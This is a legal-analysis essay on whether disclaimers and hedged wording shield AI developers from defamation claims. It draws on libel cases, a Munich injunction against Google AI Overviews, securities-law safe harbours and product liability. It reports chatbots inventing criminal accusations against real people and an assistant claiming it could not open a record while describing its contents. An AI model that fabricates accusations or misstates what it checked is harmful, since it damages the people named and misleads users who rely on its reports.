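| Grounds to investigate | "Somebody ought to look into Reed's accounts." | Facts that justified an inquiry |

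All three meanings can be defamatory. A weaker meaning usually leads to lower damages, and it may also keep the claimant from showing the serious harm to her reputation that English law has required since 2013. It is also easier to prove true, but the defendant still needs some evidence. *The Sun* could not establish grounds for suspicion merely by showing that other people had made allegations.

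A developer sued by Reed would be in a worse position than *The Sun*, because nobody had made any allegation. "There may be grounds to suspect Reed" is milder than "Reed is an embezzler", but if the model invented the grounds, both are false. The hedge would reduce the damages the developer owes, but it would not provide a defence of truth.

### Chatbots as gossips

In 2023, the American law professor Eugene Volokh applied libel law's treatment of rumour to chatbots. *Large Libel Models*, an excerpt from a longer article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, discussed a notice under Google's Bard chatbot warning that it might display inaccurate information. Volokh thought AI companies should probably post such notices. But he argued that users who accept them cannot waive the rights of the people the chatbot defames, and that an accusation is still a statement of fact when a notice accompanies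 it. A newspaper could not accuse a man of molesting children and protect itself by adding that the story might be inaccurate. In one of his examples, which is very close to the "may be wrong" version of the Reed answer, a writer who says he may be misremembering, and then recalls that a named woman was convicted of embezzlement, can still be liable.

In a later post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh imagined a newspaper called the *Daily Tattler* that labels its stories as rumour and then blames its readers for trusting them. He thought the newspaper would lose a libel suit. He allowed that there might be a policy reason to treat OpenAI more leniently, but he did not find one in ordinary libel law. Mark Walters similarly likened OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip in his suit. A gossip's reputation for inaccuracy may limit the damage from a false accusation, but it doesn't excuse making one.

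The comparison with rumour is imperfect because a chatbot's accusation may have no accuser behind it. Someone who repeats a rumour tells the listener that other people are making the accusation, which makes it more believable. Henderson and colleagues give the example of their co-author Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. ChatGPT 3.5 generated a false statement that he had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suggest that the model connected him with the subject because he has written academic articles about it.

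Readers might give an answer less weight than a rumour if they understood that it could come from nothing more than such an association. Henderson and colleagues doubt that readers understand this, and list ignorance of how ChatGPT works and of its hallucinations among the reasons people may believe it. The lack of an accuser also makes the victim's position worse. Cianci could dispute his accuser's account, whereas Lemley had nobody to answer except the company that ran the model.

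### The Munich injunction against Google

A German court has considered both the lack of an accuser and the argument that users know to check. On 20 January 2026, a search for the online bookshop Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested adding, produced a Google AI Overview. The Overview began, in translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It linked the shop to two other companies, described "subscription traps", accused the firm of changing its name to avoid identification, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

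The Munich publisher that runs the shop and a subsidiary also named in the Overview had no connection with the two companies. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied by email that it could not process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced a similar text.

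On 28 May, after a hearing in April, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted. The judgment bears that date, but some reports give a later one. Reuters' first story, Foo's *Google to appeal German court ruling assigning liability for AI Overviews*, placed the judgment on the Thursday before the story's publication on 12 June. The order is provisional and awards no damages. It forbids Google to repeat the listed accusations, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

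#### Why the Overview was Google's own statement

Google argued that it was acting only as a search engine, displaying other people's information. Germany's highest civil court had held in 2018 that a search engine generally must act against a linked page only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. If that rule had applied, Google might have won, because it maintained that the publishers had never shown an obvious violation.

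The Munich judges decided that an AI Overview is different from a list of links. The text answered the question with a "Yes", organised the material under its own headings and added advice. More importantly, it contained accusations that were not in the linked pages. None of those pages connected the publishers with the two companies, and the one Google listed first, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers. The judges attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence how it worked.

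The judges also considered who else the publishers could sue. The websites had not made the accusations, so if Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, a victim of a less obvious one would have no effective remedy against anyone. The judges treated this as a reason against limiting Google's responsibility. A shield would create the same problem for Reed.

The ruling did not require fault. According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), an injunction of this kind can be granted against whoever caused the interference, whether or not they were careless. That makes the ruling less useful to a plaintiff seeking damages in the United States, where Reed would have to prove at least negligence.

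#### Why the chance to check did not help

Google told the court that users could follow the links and generally knew not to trust AI-generated text blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker is normally still liable for a statement that further research could disprove. They relied on German cases about people who read only a magazine's front page. Under those cases, a headline that makes sense by itself has to be lawful by itself. The judges added that if Google were right, the feature would be much less useful, because users would have to check every link.

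This differs from *Charleston*, where the English judges assumed that the ordinary reader finishes the article. A German court may protect the person defamed against readers who stop at the headline. For an AI summary at the top of a results page, the German assumption that some readers stop early seems closer to how people search. Judge Durkin made a similar observation about ordinary users in *Keene*. An English court might accept a clear correction lower in the same answer, but it would still have to decide whether to assume that the ordinary reader also follows links to other websites.

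The Munich judgment does not settle what effect a disclaimer can have. The security association ASIS reported that the court had found a disclaimer insufficient, but the judges observed that the Overview contained no indication that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. An icon beside the Overview opened a box with information about the sources, but the judges did not treat this as a warning. Google could argue in a later case that a prominent notice beside the text makes a difference. The judges' remarks about further research suggest that this argument would be hard to win, but the court did not have to decide the point.

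#### The treatment of hedged wording

The ruling is more informative about hedges inside the text. The first Overview had a heading about the features of the "alleged" scam. A second, on 26 January, began more cautiously: "Yes, there are indications of scams and dubious practices". The injunction covers both versions. Google may not state that the publisher running Verlagshaus24 commits fraud, or that there are indications of fraud. In *Chase*'s terms, the court prohibited a claim about grounds for suspicion as well as a claim about guilt.

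German law recognises that a hedge can turn a statement of fact into an opinion, which has stronger protection. The judges quoted a 2025 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court, under which a conclusion that readers can recognise as a presumption is generally an opinion. They classified "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion overall. After weighing Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation, they still prohibited it because it rested mainly on a nonexistent connection with the two companies.

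The judges had another reason to give Google's side less weight. An opinion deserves protection partly because a person holds it and wants to take part in public debate. An algorithm produced the Overview, which expressed nobody's conviction, so the judges regarded it mainly as part of Google's commercial activity. If courts outside Germany agree, a phrase such as "I think" will give a chatbot's developer less protection than it gives a columnist, because the chatbot's phrase reports no one's thought.

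#### The appeal and a conflicting decision

Google told Reuters on 12 June that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal. No appeal court had reported a decision by early December 2026. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, called the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Another German court had already taken a different approach.

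On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results about imitation scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges reasoned that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, and that the search company merely provides the technical framework. The Munich judges had attributed the text to Google mainly because it contained an invented accusation, which the Berlin case did not involve. But the two courts disagree about how users see AI summaries, and a higher court will probably have to choose between them.

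### Law that discounts the small print

Opponents of a shield also find support outside libel law, in cases where customers could have discovered the truth by reading more carefully. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, judges an advertisement by the net impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer. If the advertisement as a whole misleads people, an accurate disclosure does not make it lawful.

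In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the appeals court held that a mailing was deceptive even though its small print was true. The defendants had posted cheques, usually for $3.50, to individuals and small businesses, attached to a form that resembled an invoice. Under the small print on the back, anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay monthly for internet access. About 225,000 recipients cashed one, and fewer than 1% of them ever used the service.

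In *Removatron v. FTC* (1989), which concerned a machine advertised as removing hair permanently, another appeals court held that a qualification must be prominent and clear enough to change the apparent meaning of the claim. Anything less is likely to leave people with "contradictory double meanings". The phrase would also fit a chatbot that says it cannot open a file and then summarises it. Reed could not rely on these cases directly, because they are about what sellers tell their customers, but they suggest that American judges are used to asking whether a warning worked, not just whether it was there.

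In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over an answer from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page that stated the opposite, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a "remarkable submission". The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

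Moffatt recovered about C$650 in damages, and the decision binds no other court. The chatbot hadn't hedged, so the tribunal did not have to consider a warning. The case is useful mainly against the argument that a link to the correct information protects the company. Moffatt also sued as a user, as the business owner might. And an airline answering questions about its own fares is much better placed to be right than a general chatbot answering questions about an accountant.

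European data-protection law may offer Reed a more direct route. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and noyb argued that OpenAI could not satisfy that duty by showing users a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

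The complaint is one side's argument, and regulators may not agree with it. But a duty of accuracy does not depend on what a reasonable reader would believe, so the usual case for a shield does not apply to it. The Munich judges could not consider the regulation because it protects only natural persons and the plaintiffs were companies. Reed could rely on it if she lived in Europe.

### Whether the rule would endanger all fallible speech

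Supporters of a shield reply that everyone who gives information is sometimes wrong, and that a hedge is the honest way to admit it. If saying "I may be wrong" never protects an unsure speaker, they can only stay silent or risk liability. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considered a version of this argument, in which a chatbot's answer is a useful first attempt at research that the user will then improve. Volokh thought it was perhaps the best argument for immunity.

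How well a hedge protects the person accused depends on whether the user checks the claim. A journalist has good reason to verify an accusation before publishing it, but a business owner with five accountants to choose from can hire a different one, which takes less effort than checking a court register. If Reed is the accountant passed over, no one researches the accusation beyond the AI's first attempt, and she never gets an opportunity to correct it.

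Litigation costs are another concern. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* acknowledged that once courts allow any claims over AI output, many more will follow, whether or not they are sound. Grünecker worries that attributing every generated response to the provider would encourage overly restrictive moderation. Google argued in Munich that liability could make it impossible to use AI in search at all, but the judges found that it had neither explained nor substantiated this claim.

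Opponents of a shield can answer that libel law already protects fallible speakers by other means, such as the American requirement of fault. Many legal systems also give a qualified privilege to people who write references for former employees or report suspicions to the police, so they are not liable for honest mistakes. This privilege comes from the communication's purpose and limited audience. A cautious tone may be evidence of honesty, but the privilege does not require one.

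The answer is convincing for human speakers, but somewhat less so for chatbots. Nobody has settled what reasonable care requires of a developer, or whether a privilege made for people who honestly believe what they report can apply to a system that believes nothing. The objection is also stronger where a plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault, as in the Munich case. The judges there saw some merit in it, remarking that Google might be required to review a statement only after a complaint. They did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice.

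Those who reject a shield need not want developers held liable for every error. Henderson and colleagues oppose broad immunity but also caution against broad liability, and want the law to encourage investment in specific technical safeguards. Volokh would also give weight to whether a company had notice of a particular falsehood.

### How the position applies to Dana Reed

People who hold this view see the bare sentence and the version with the footer as practically the same accusation. Under *Charleston*, an English court could consider the footer as part of the whole, but the footer does not mention Reed and falls far short of correcting the sentence above it.

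In English law, "charged with embezzlement" does not mean "guilty of embezzlement", and a court would probably read the sentence, even without a hedge, as stating reasonable grounds to suspect. Adding "may be wrong" might weaken that meaning slightly. But the sentence also reports a criminal charge in 2021 that was never brought, and that part is false whichever meaning the court gives the accusation. In the United States, Volokh's example of the writer who may be misremembering points towards the same result.

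When an AI system says it "could not open" a court record, it implies that the record exists. That implication would count against the developer under *Milkovich*, where the Supreme Court was concerned that listeners assume a speaker knows undisclosed facts.

The "guessing" answer is the hardest case for this position. It gives the reader the whole basis for the accusation, a similar name and no record, and Brennan would probably have regarded it as conjecture that readers can evaluate for themselves. A strict opponent of a shield would answer that the disclosed facts concern someone else and support no conclusion about Reed, so the assistant had no reason to include the accusation. The Munich judges' treatment of opinions with a false basis only partly supports this reply, because the Overview presented its false connection as real, while the "guessing" answer discloses that there is none.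 A court that took *Milkovich* seriously could rule for either side, and if Reed won, the disclosure should at least reduce her damages.

The business owner gains much less from this position than Reed does, because the repetition rule protects reputations and does not help a customer justify relying on a hedged answer. In Germany, Reed could seek an injunction without proving that anyone was careless, but it would only stop the answer from appearing again and would not compensate her for the clients who had already left.

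## Why a third view protects only specific warnings that match the real risk

People who take a third view would protect a developer when the reader could learn something true about the particular claim from the warning, such as "I found no record and am guessing." They would give no credit for boilerplate that would fit any claim, such as a footer that appears under thousands of correct answers. Supporters of a shield struggle to explain why that footer should count, while opponents struggle to explain why the specific warning should count for nothing.

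Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers about people and 10 of them are false. A warning footer under all 100 leaves the reader with the same 10% chance that any one answer is wrong. If the assistant instead adds "I found no record of this" to 8 of the false answers and 4 of the 90 true ones, an answer with those words is false two times in three, compared with about 2% of the time for an answer without them. The reader now knows which 12 answers to check first. This hedge is informative because it appears more often on false answers than on true ones. The same words would not help the reader if the assistant added them to every answer.

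American securities law has the most developed version of this idea, because companies that sell shares and bonds have long attached warnings to optimistic statements and been sued by investors despite the warnings.

### Warnings about a casino

In November 1988, Donald Trump's companies sold $675 million of bonds to buy and finish the Taj Mahal, a partly built casino in Atlantic City. In the prospectus, the document that describes an investment to buyers, the partnership stated its belief that the casino would earn enough to pay all the interest and principal. The casino opened in April 1990. When bondholders learned that the developers planned to file for bankruptcy, they sued, arguing that the partnership had never honestly or reasonably held that belief.

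In *In Re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the investors' claims. Judge Edward Becker pointed to warnings about the same risk as the optimistic sentence. Investors had been warned that the casino had no operating history, that nobody had experience running such a large one in Atlantic City, and that one interest payment fell due before the busy summer season. The sentence right after the optimistic one also contained a warning that results might not meet expectations. Becker concluded that no reasonable investor who read these warnings would have given the optimistic sentence any real weight.

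Lawyers call this the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Becker saw it as a new name for the old principle that courts should read a statement in context. In his view, a good warning makes a misleading statement immaterial, or too unimportant to affect a reasonable investor's decision. He added that a vague or blanket disclaimer is ordinarily not enough, and that warnings must be "substantive and tailored" to the statement in dispute. FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* reported that virtually all the federal appeals courts had adopted the doctrine in some form. Some of those courts reasoned instead that the warning makes it unreasonable to rely on the statement.

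Becker also discussed a 1991 Supreme Court decision, *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg*, which limited the doctrine. True statements can discredit a misleading one beside them, but not if only a financial analyst would notice the conflict. Users face a similar difficulty when a chatbot says it could not open a file and then describes the contents. A programmer may see at once that the description must be invented, but many other people would not.

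### The safe harbour for forecasts

In 1995 Congress wrote a version of the doctrine into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Lawyers call the provision a safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions. It applies to private lawsuits over "forward-looking" statements, such as revenue projections and management's plans. These are the main clauses of the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*:

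| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| (a) | The protection covers companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and certain people who speak or work for them. |
| (b) | It does not cover formal financial statements, a company's first sale of shares to the public, or companies with certain recent convictions or fraud orders. |
| (c)(1)(A)(i) | A company is not liable for a forecast if it identifies it as one and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ. |
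| (c)(1)(A)(ii) | *Or* it is not liable if the forecast is immaterial. |
| (c)(1)(B) | *Or* it is not liable if the plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. If the speaker is a company, an executive officer must have made or approved the forecast with that knowledge. |
| (c)(2) | Someone who makes a forecast aloud can refer listeners to a written warning that is easy to obtain. |
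| (d) | The section creates no duty to update a forecast. |
| (e) | A judge who is deciding whether to dismiss the case must consider any accompanying warning whose contents are not in serious dispute. |

The word "or" in clause (c)(1) has caused a long dispute. Read literally, it means that a company with a meaningful warning escapes liability even if its executives knew the forecast was false. Cooley's *Important 9th Circuit Private Securities Litigation Reform Act Case Decided Today* reported that a federal appeals court had accepted this reading in 2010, joining other appeals courts. The congressional report on the bill supports it, stating in a passage quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss that courts applying the first part "should not examine the state of mind" of the speaker. The literal reading is also practical, because a judge can compare the forecast with the warning and dismiss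 a weak suit before both sides spend heavily on finding out what the executives knew.

The objection is that the rule could protect liars. The best-known illustration comes from *In re Prudential Sec. Inc. Ltd. Partner. Lit*, a 1996 case in the Southern District of New York about partnerships that bought used passenger jets to lease out and later resell. The prospectuses warned about the market for the aircraft, but investors produced evidence that the sponsor's own experts had predicted a drastic fall in resale values. The judge compared such a warning to that of a hiker who tells his companion to walk slowly because there might be a ditch ahead, when he is almost certain that the Grand Canyon is one foot away. He held that the "bespeaks caution" doctrine does not protect statements that the defendant knew were false.

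The partnerships had sold their units before Congress passed the statute, so the judge applied only the older doctrine. But even a court that accepts the literal reading of "or" can ask whether a warning about a minor danger is meaningful when the real danger is far greater.

### What makes a warning meaningful

Baxter International, a maker of medical products, forecast in November 2001 that its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens" the following year. In July 2002 it published disappointing results, and its shares fell from $43 to $32. Its warnings had listed many risks, from interest rates to product testing, and did not change during this period. According to the investors who sued, however, Baxter had closed the plants that made its cheapest dialysis products, and a sterility failure had forced it to destroy batches of a major product at a cost of more than $10 million.

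Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the Seventh Circuit's *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated* (2004), complained that the statute's requirement of a meaningful warning "is not itself meaningful". A company needs the protection only when its statements have misled people, and those people can always argue that the warning was inadequate. He still required a company to identify the principal risks as they stand when it speaks, though it does not have to foresee the particular event that spoils its forecast. It can't just list its lines of business and add that any of them might have problems. Without evidence, the court could not tell whether Baxter had named its main risks, so it let the suit continue.

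Easterbrook also suggested that a more helpful warning would have given a range for Baxter's growth, such as 8% to 18%, and the probability that growth would fall below 10%. He did not think the statute required this, and he worried that demanding too much would lead companies to stop making forecasts. Chatbot developers can apply the same idea by having a model attach a probability to every answer, but the probabilities would be useful only if they were well calibrated.

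*Slayton v. American Express* (2010), described by Paul, Weiss (2010), involved a warning that failed. In May 2001 American Express reported a quarterly loss of $182 million on a portfolio of risky debt and forecast "substantially lower" losses for the rest of the year. It also warned that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could cause further losses. Two months later it announced another $826 million in losses. The appeals court thought the warning came close to boilerplate, since it amounted to saying that the portfolio would lose money if it deteriorated. "AI can make mistakes" has the same weakness, because the user learns only that an answer will be wrong if the AI has made a mistake.

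American Express had also used the same wording in earlier filings, before it received new information about the debt. The judges took this as a sign that the company had not tailored the warning to the new forecast. They found Congress's instructions hard to follow, because they had to decide which risks were realistic at the time while ignoring what the executives knew. They invited Congress to clarify this.

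American Express still won, though the judges considered the case close, because the investors had not alleged enough to show that its executives actually knew the forecast was false. The company lost one defence by failing to give a good warning, but the investors still had to establish everything else. Reed would have to do the same if a court gave the developer no credit for a hedge.

A more recent ruling concerns warnings about harm that has already begun. Funko, which sells figurines of film and television characters, warned investors in March and May 2022 that it "could have excess inventory" and might have to discard some. Shareholders said that it had destroyed no unsellable stock for two years and that this stock filled a quarter of one warehouse. That November the company wrote off millions of figurines, and its shares lost more than half their value. The Ninth Circuit held in *Construction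 Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc* (2026) that the safe harbour did not cover the inventory warning. In a passage quoted by the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi, the court reasoned that a warning about a future risk is also a "comment on the present state of affairs", since investors will infer that nothing has gone wrong so far.

The court was deciding whether the case could proceed, so Funko's shareholders have not yet proved their allegations. Roberts (2026), a lawyer who edits a blog on securities litigation, predicted that the ruling would be controversial because many courts regard risk warnings as forward-looking. *The Circuits Are Split in How They Apply the Safe Harbor* (Foster, Milstead and Clark-Clough, 2026) described the decision as a departure from other appeals courts' approach.

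The reasoning would count against a developer that keeps displaying a general notice after someone reports a specific false accusation, as Starbuck says he did to Google. The notice warns only that errors are possible, when the developer has already received a report of a particular one. A developer could fairly reply that a notice covering billions of answers cannot list each known error. But the developer could correct or block the reported answer, which would help the victim more than a better notice.

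### When "I believe" misleads

Some hedges present a claim as a belief. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued too.

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Saying "I think the coffee is hot" does not express the certainty of "the coffee is hot." But a speaker who does not hold the belief she states has misstated a fact about her own mind. An opinion can also contain a separate factual claim. Kagan imagined a chief executive who says she believes her televisions have the sharpest picture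 because they use a patented technology. If they don't use it, that part of her statement is false even though she said "I believe."

Even a sincere opinion can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Investors may reasonably assume that a company made some inquiry before giving an opinion on a legal question, so "we believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead them if nobody had consulted a lawyer. But Kagan wrote that an opinion is not misleading merely because the company knows of one contrary fact, and that investors have to read the opinion together with the hedges and disclaimers around it. She also wrote, in a passage quoted by the law firm White & Case, that identifying a specific omission that makes an opinion misleading is "no small task for an investor".

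Suppose an assistant searches court records for Reed, finds nothing, and writes "I believe Dana Reed was charged with embezzlement in 2021". It may make no sense to ask whether the assistant sincerely believes this, and the Munich judges thought an AI Overview expressed nobody's conviction. Kagan's rule about omissions is easier to apply because it depends on what a reader would assume about the inquiry. A user who watched the assistant search the records would probably assume it had found something, and the developer's logs would show that it had not. "I believe" would then make the answer more misleading than admitting that the search had found nothing.

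If the assistant had no search tool and the user knew it, the user would have less reason to assume it had looked into the matter. A chatbot's reply is also much less formal than the document in *Omnicare*, which a company must file before it may sell securities. Libel law has no separate rule about omissions of this kind, but *Milkovich* supports a similar result because the Supreme Court accepted that an opinion can imply undisclosed facts.

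### Where the comparison with investors breaks down

The safe harbour is for forecasts. Nobody can know next year's revenue, and investors may be better off with a company's honest estimate than with silence. But whether a prosecutor charged Reed in 2021 is already settled, and someone can look it up. Congress left formal financial statements, which mostly record what has already happened, out of the safe harbour. An accusation about 2021 is more like an entry in those statements than like Baxter's growth forecast.

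The judge-made rules fit chatbots somewhat better than the 1995 statute does. *Becker* applied "bespeaks caution" to opinions as well as forecasts, and the statement in *Omnicare* was about whether the company's existing contracts were lawful. People can be as uncertain about past events as about future ones, and an honest hedge can express that uncertainty. So *Omnicare* is a more useful model for AI, although it gives developers less protection.

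A more serious difference is that a warning can reach investors through the share price. The plaintiffs in *Asher*, who did not claim to have read Baxter's forecasts, argued that professional traders had relied on those forecasts and pushed up the price that everyone paid. Easterbrook replied that if false optimism reached the plaintiffs through the price, the warnings must have too, because traders would have taken both into account. Some people may hear the accusation against Reed without its hedge, and no market combines the two into a fair estimate of her honesty.

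Investors are also paid to take risks. The Taj Mahal bonds offered 14% interest when high-quality corporate bonds paid about 9%. The buyers accepted a chance of loss in return for the extra interest, and the warnings helped them decide whether it was enough. The business owner who consults an assistant makes a similar but smaller bargain, accepting some errors in exchange for a quick answer. Reed gets nothing in return for the risk that the assistant will falsely say she committed a crime.

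It is also unclear who has to know that an AI answer is false. Under the safe harbour, when a company makes a statement, that person is the executive officer who made or approved it. No executive reads a chatbot's reply before the user does, so if Congress copied that clause for AI, plaintiffs could almost never satisfy it, and the developer would win even when the answer had no hedge. A court could instead consider what the assistant retrieved, what the developer's tests had found, and whether anyone had complained about the same accusation. A plaintiff could request these records, though none fully shows what information the model absorbed in training.

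*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes a standard for AI systems that does not depend on what the systems believe. Developers would have to prevent "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. An accusation that a system writes after its search finds nothing would probably qualify. A court that adopted this standard would still have to decide how much credit to give a hedge.

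### A test for chatbots

The securities cases suggest three conditions that a hedge might have to meet. The test is adapted from those cases, and no court has applied it to AI.

1. The hedge is specific to the claim, so that the reader learns the real weakness in the evidence for it. Becker and Easterbrook asked for something similar when they required warnings tailored to the forecast.
2. The hedge is placed with the claim, in the same sentence or right beside it. The statute requires a warning to accompany a forecast, and someone who copies an accusation is more likely to copy a hedge that is part of it.
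3. The assistant uses the hedge more often on false answers than on true ones. American Express's reused warning was suspect because it had stayed the same when the risk changed.

The developer would also lose protection if it already knew that the particular accusation was false, for the reason given in the Grand Canyon illustration. Applied to the Reed answers, the test gives these results:

| Version | Specific to the claim? | Placed with it? | More frequent on false answers? | Result |
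|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | No hedge | No hedge | No hedge | Not protected |
| Footer | No | No, it is at the foot of the page | No, it appears on every answer | Not protected |
| May be wrong | No, it gives no reason for doubt | Yes | Depends on how the assistant uses it | Not protected |
| Could not open | No, it implies that a record exists | Yes | Depends on how the assistant uses it | Not protected |
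| Guessing | Yes | Yes | Plausibly, but the developer needs evidence | Protected if the evidence supports it |
| Refusal | No accusation to qualify | No accusation to qualify | No accusation to qualify | Needs no protection |

The result for "may be wrong" is the most debatable. If the developer could show that its assistant used those words on most false accusations and hardly any true ones, a reader who knew that would learn a lot from them, even without a reason for the doubt. The same is true of a well-calibrated "I am 30% sure". The safe harbour requires companies to name risks, not probabilities, so a strict adaptation would still reject both hedges. Easterbrook's remarks about ranges weigh against rejecting them, and a user deciding whether to make a phone call may find an accurate probability more useful than a reason. But few users know how an assistant's wording relates to its errors,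 whereas anyone can understand "I found no record".

The third condition also needs a threshold. If an assistant hedged 55% of its false answers and 50% of its true ones, it would technically pass. But if 10% of all its answers were false, a hedged answer would still have only about an 11% chance of being false. A court would have to require a much larger difference. It would also have to decide which answers to compare, because an assistant might hedge well about chemistry and badly about criminal records. Developers can check large samples of answers, which Baxter could not do with its forecasts, but the plaintiff would usually need the developer's data to dispute the result.

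This would make the test slower than its supporters might like. The placement condition helps, because a plaintiff who quotes the accusation will normally have to quote the hedge too. The judge would then avoid the problem in *Starbuck* and *Keene*, where Google could not yet establish which warnings people had seen. But no judge could tell from the complaint alone how often the hedge appears on false answers. Developers would get an early dismissal only if courts accepted published test results or dropped the frequency condition. If courts dropped it, an assistant could learn to write "I found no record and am guessing" under every answer.

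The test works best against the business owner's claim. An owner who reads that the assistant found no record gets the kind of warning the bondholders got, in time to act on it. For Reed, a hedge that passes the test makes readers less likely to believe the accusation, but some may still avoid her. One compromise would be to let such a hedge defeat the owner's claim but only reduce Reed's damages, as a weaker meaning on the *Chase* scale usually does in England.

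## Why a fourth view looks at how the system was built

A fourth group thinks the developer should be judged by how it built and managed the system, rather than by a single sentence and its hedge, as in the positions described so far. When an assistant falsely accuses Dana Reed of embezzlement, they ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to prevent such accusations, detect the ones that got through and correct them after a complaint. A warning counts in the developer's favour as one of those steps, but it doesn't make up for leaving out the others.

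This view is appealing largely because a model's wording varies by chance. When Walters and Riehl re-entered Riehl's prompts the next day, neither got the accusation again. An assistant might include "I may be wrong" in its answer about Reed on Monday and leave it out on Tuesday, although the developer was equally careful on both days. If liability depends on the answer's wording, the developer could win one case and lose the other.

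### Design defects and warning defects

American lawyers often start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Section 2 distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

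An assistant that invents court records and displays no notice could have both a design defect and a warning defect. Adding a notice would cure only the warning defect. Under comment l, part of the official commentary on section 2, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The comment's reasons are that a warning may not reach people, that they may not be paying attention, or that they may have too little motivation to heed it. Reed never sees the warning about AI mistakes, and the business owner can hire someone else.

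The Texas Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker thrown into the air by an explosion. Martinez had just taken another 16-inch tyre off the same wheel, so he assumed the sizes matched. The tyre exploded and seriously injured him. The court upheld his compensation because the manufacturer could have used a stronger bead, the reinforced edge that grips the wheel. A user who has received several correct answers in a row from an assistant is in a similar position to Martinez, because their experience seems to contradict the warning.

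The Institute's earlier *Restatement*, from 1965, was more favorable to manufacturers. Under its rule, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product was not defective if it was safe for anyone who did. Some American courts still prefer that rule, which is close to the argument for shielding developers.

Comment l also protects developers, because an adequate warning is normally enough when no safer design is reasonably available. OpenAI's expert in *Walters* claimed that no developer could feasibly check answers in near real time. Supporters of the design view would accept that as a relevant defence, but they would want evidence for it and would reconsider it as the technology improved.

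Whether a precaution is reasonable depends partly on its cost. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an assistant writes a million answers a year that accuse named people of wrongdoing, and 1% of them are false. If one in fifty of those 10,000 false accusations costs its victim $20,000, the total loss is $4 million. A footer that prevents a tenth of this loss leaves $3.6 million. An automatic check that costs 20 cents per accusation, or $200,000 a year, and catches 70% of the false ones would prevent about $2.5 million of that. Omitting the check would be negligent even though the footer did some good. But omitting it might be reasonable if the check also blocked a tenth of the true accusations, because users would lose 99,000 accurate answers,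 some of them about people they had good reason to avoid.

Reed has no physical injury to sue over, so supporters would borrow the design analysis from product liability. They would use it to decide whether the developer was negligent, which Reed has to prove in a libel suit anyway. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, describes an article by Nina Brown that takes a product liability approach to defamation by AI. Eugene Volokh reached a similar position in the same symposium.

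### Safer designs for statements about people

A plaintiff who makes this argument has to name something the developer could have done differently. These are the main candidates for false claims about people:

| Safer design | Effect on the Reed answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check quotations and citations against their sources | Removes an invented newspaper quotation or a link to a page that doesn't mention her | Does nothing about an accusation that cites no source |
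| Decline when retrieval fails | Stops after "I could not open the court record" | Does not affect answers written without a search |
| Recheck accusations before showing them | Withholds the charge if a second look finds no support | Adds cost and delay, and may repeat the original mistake |
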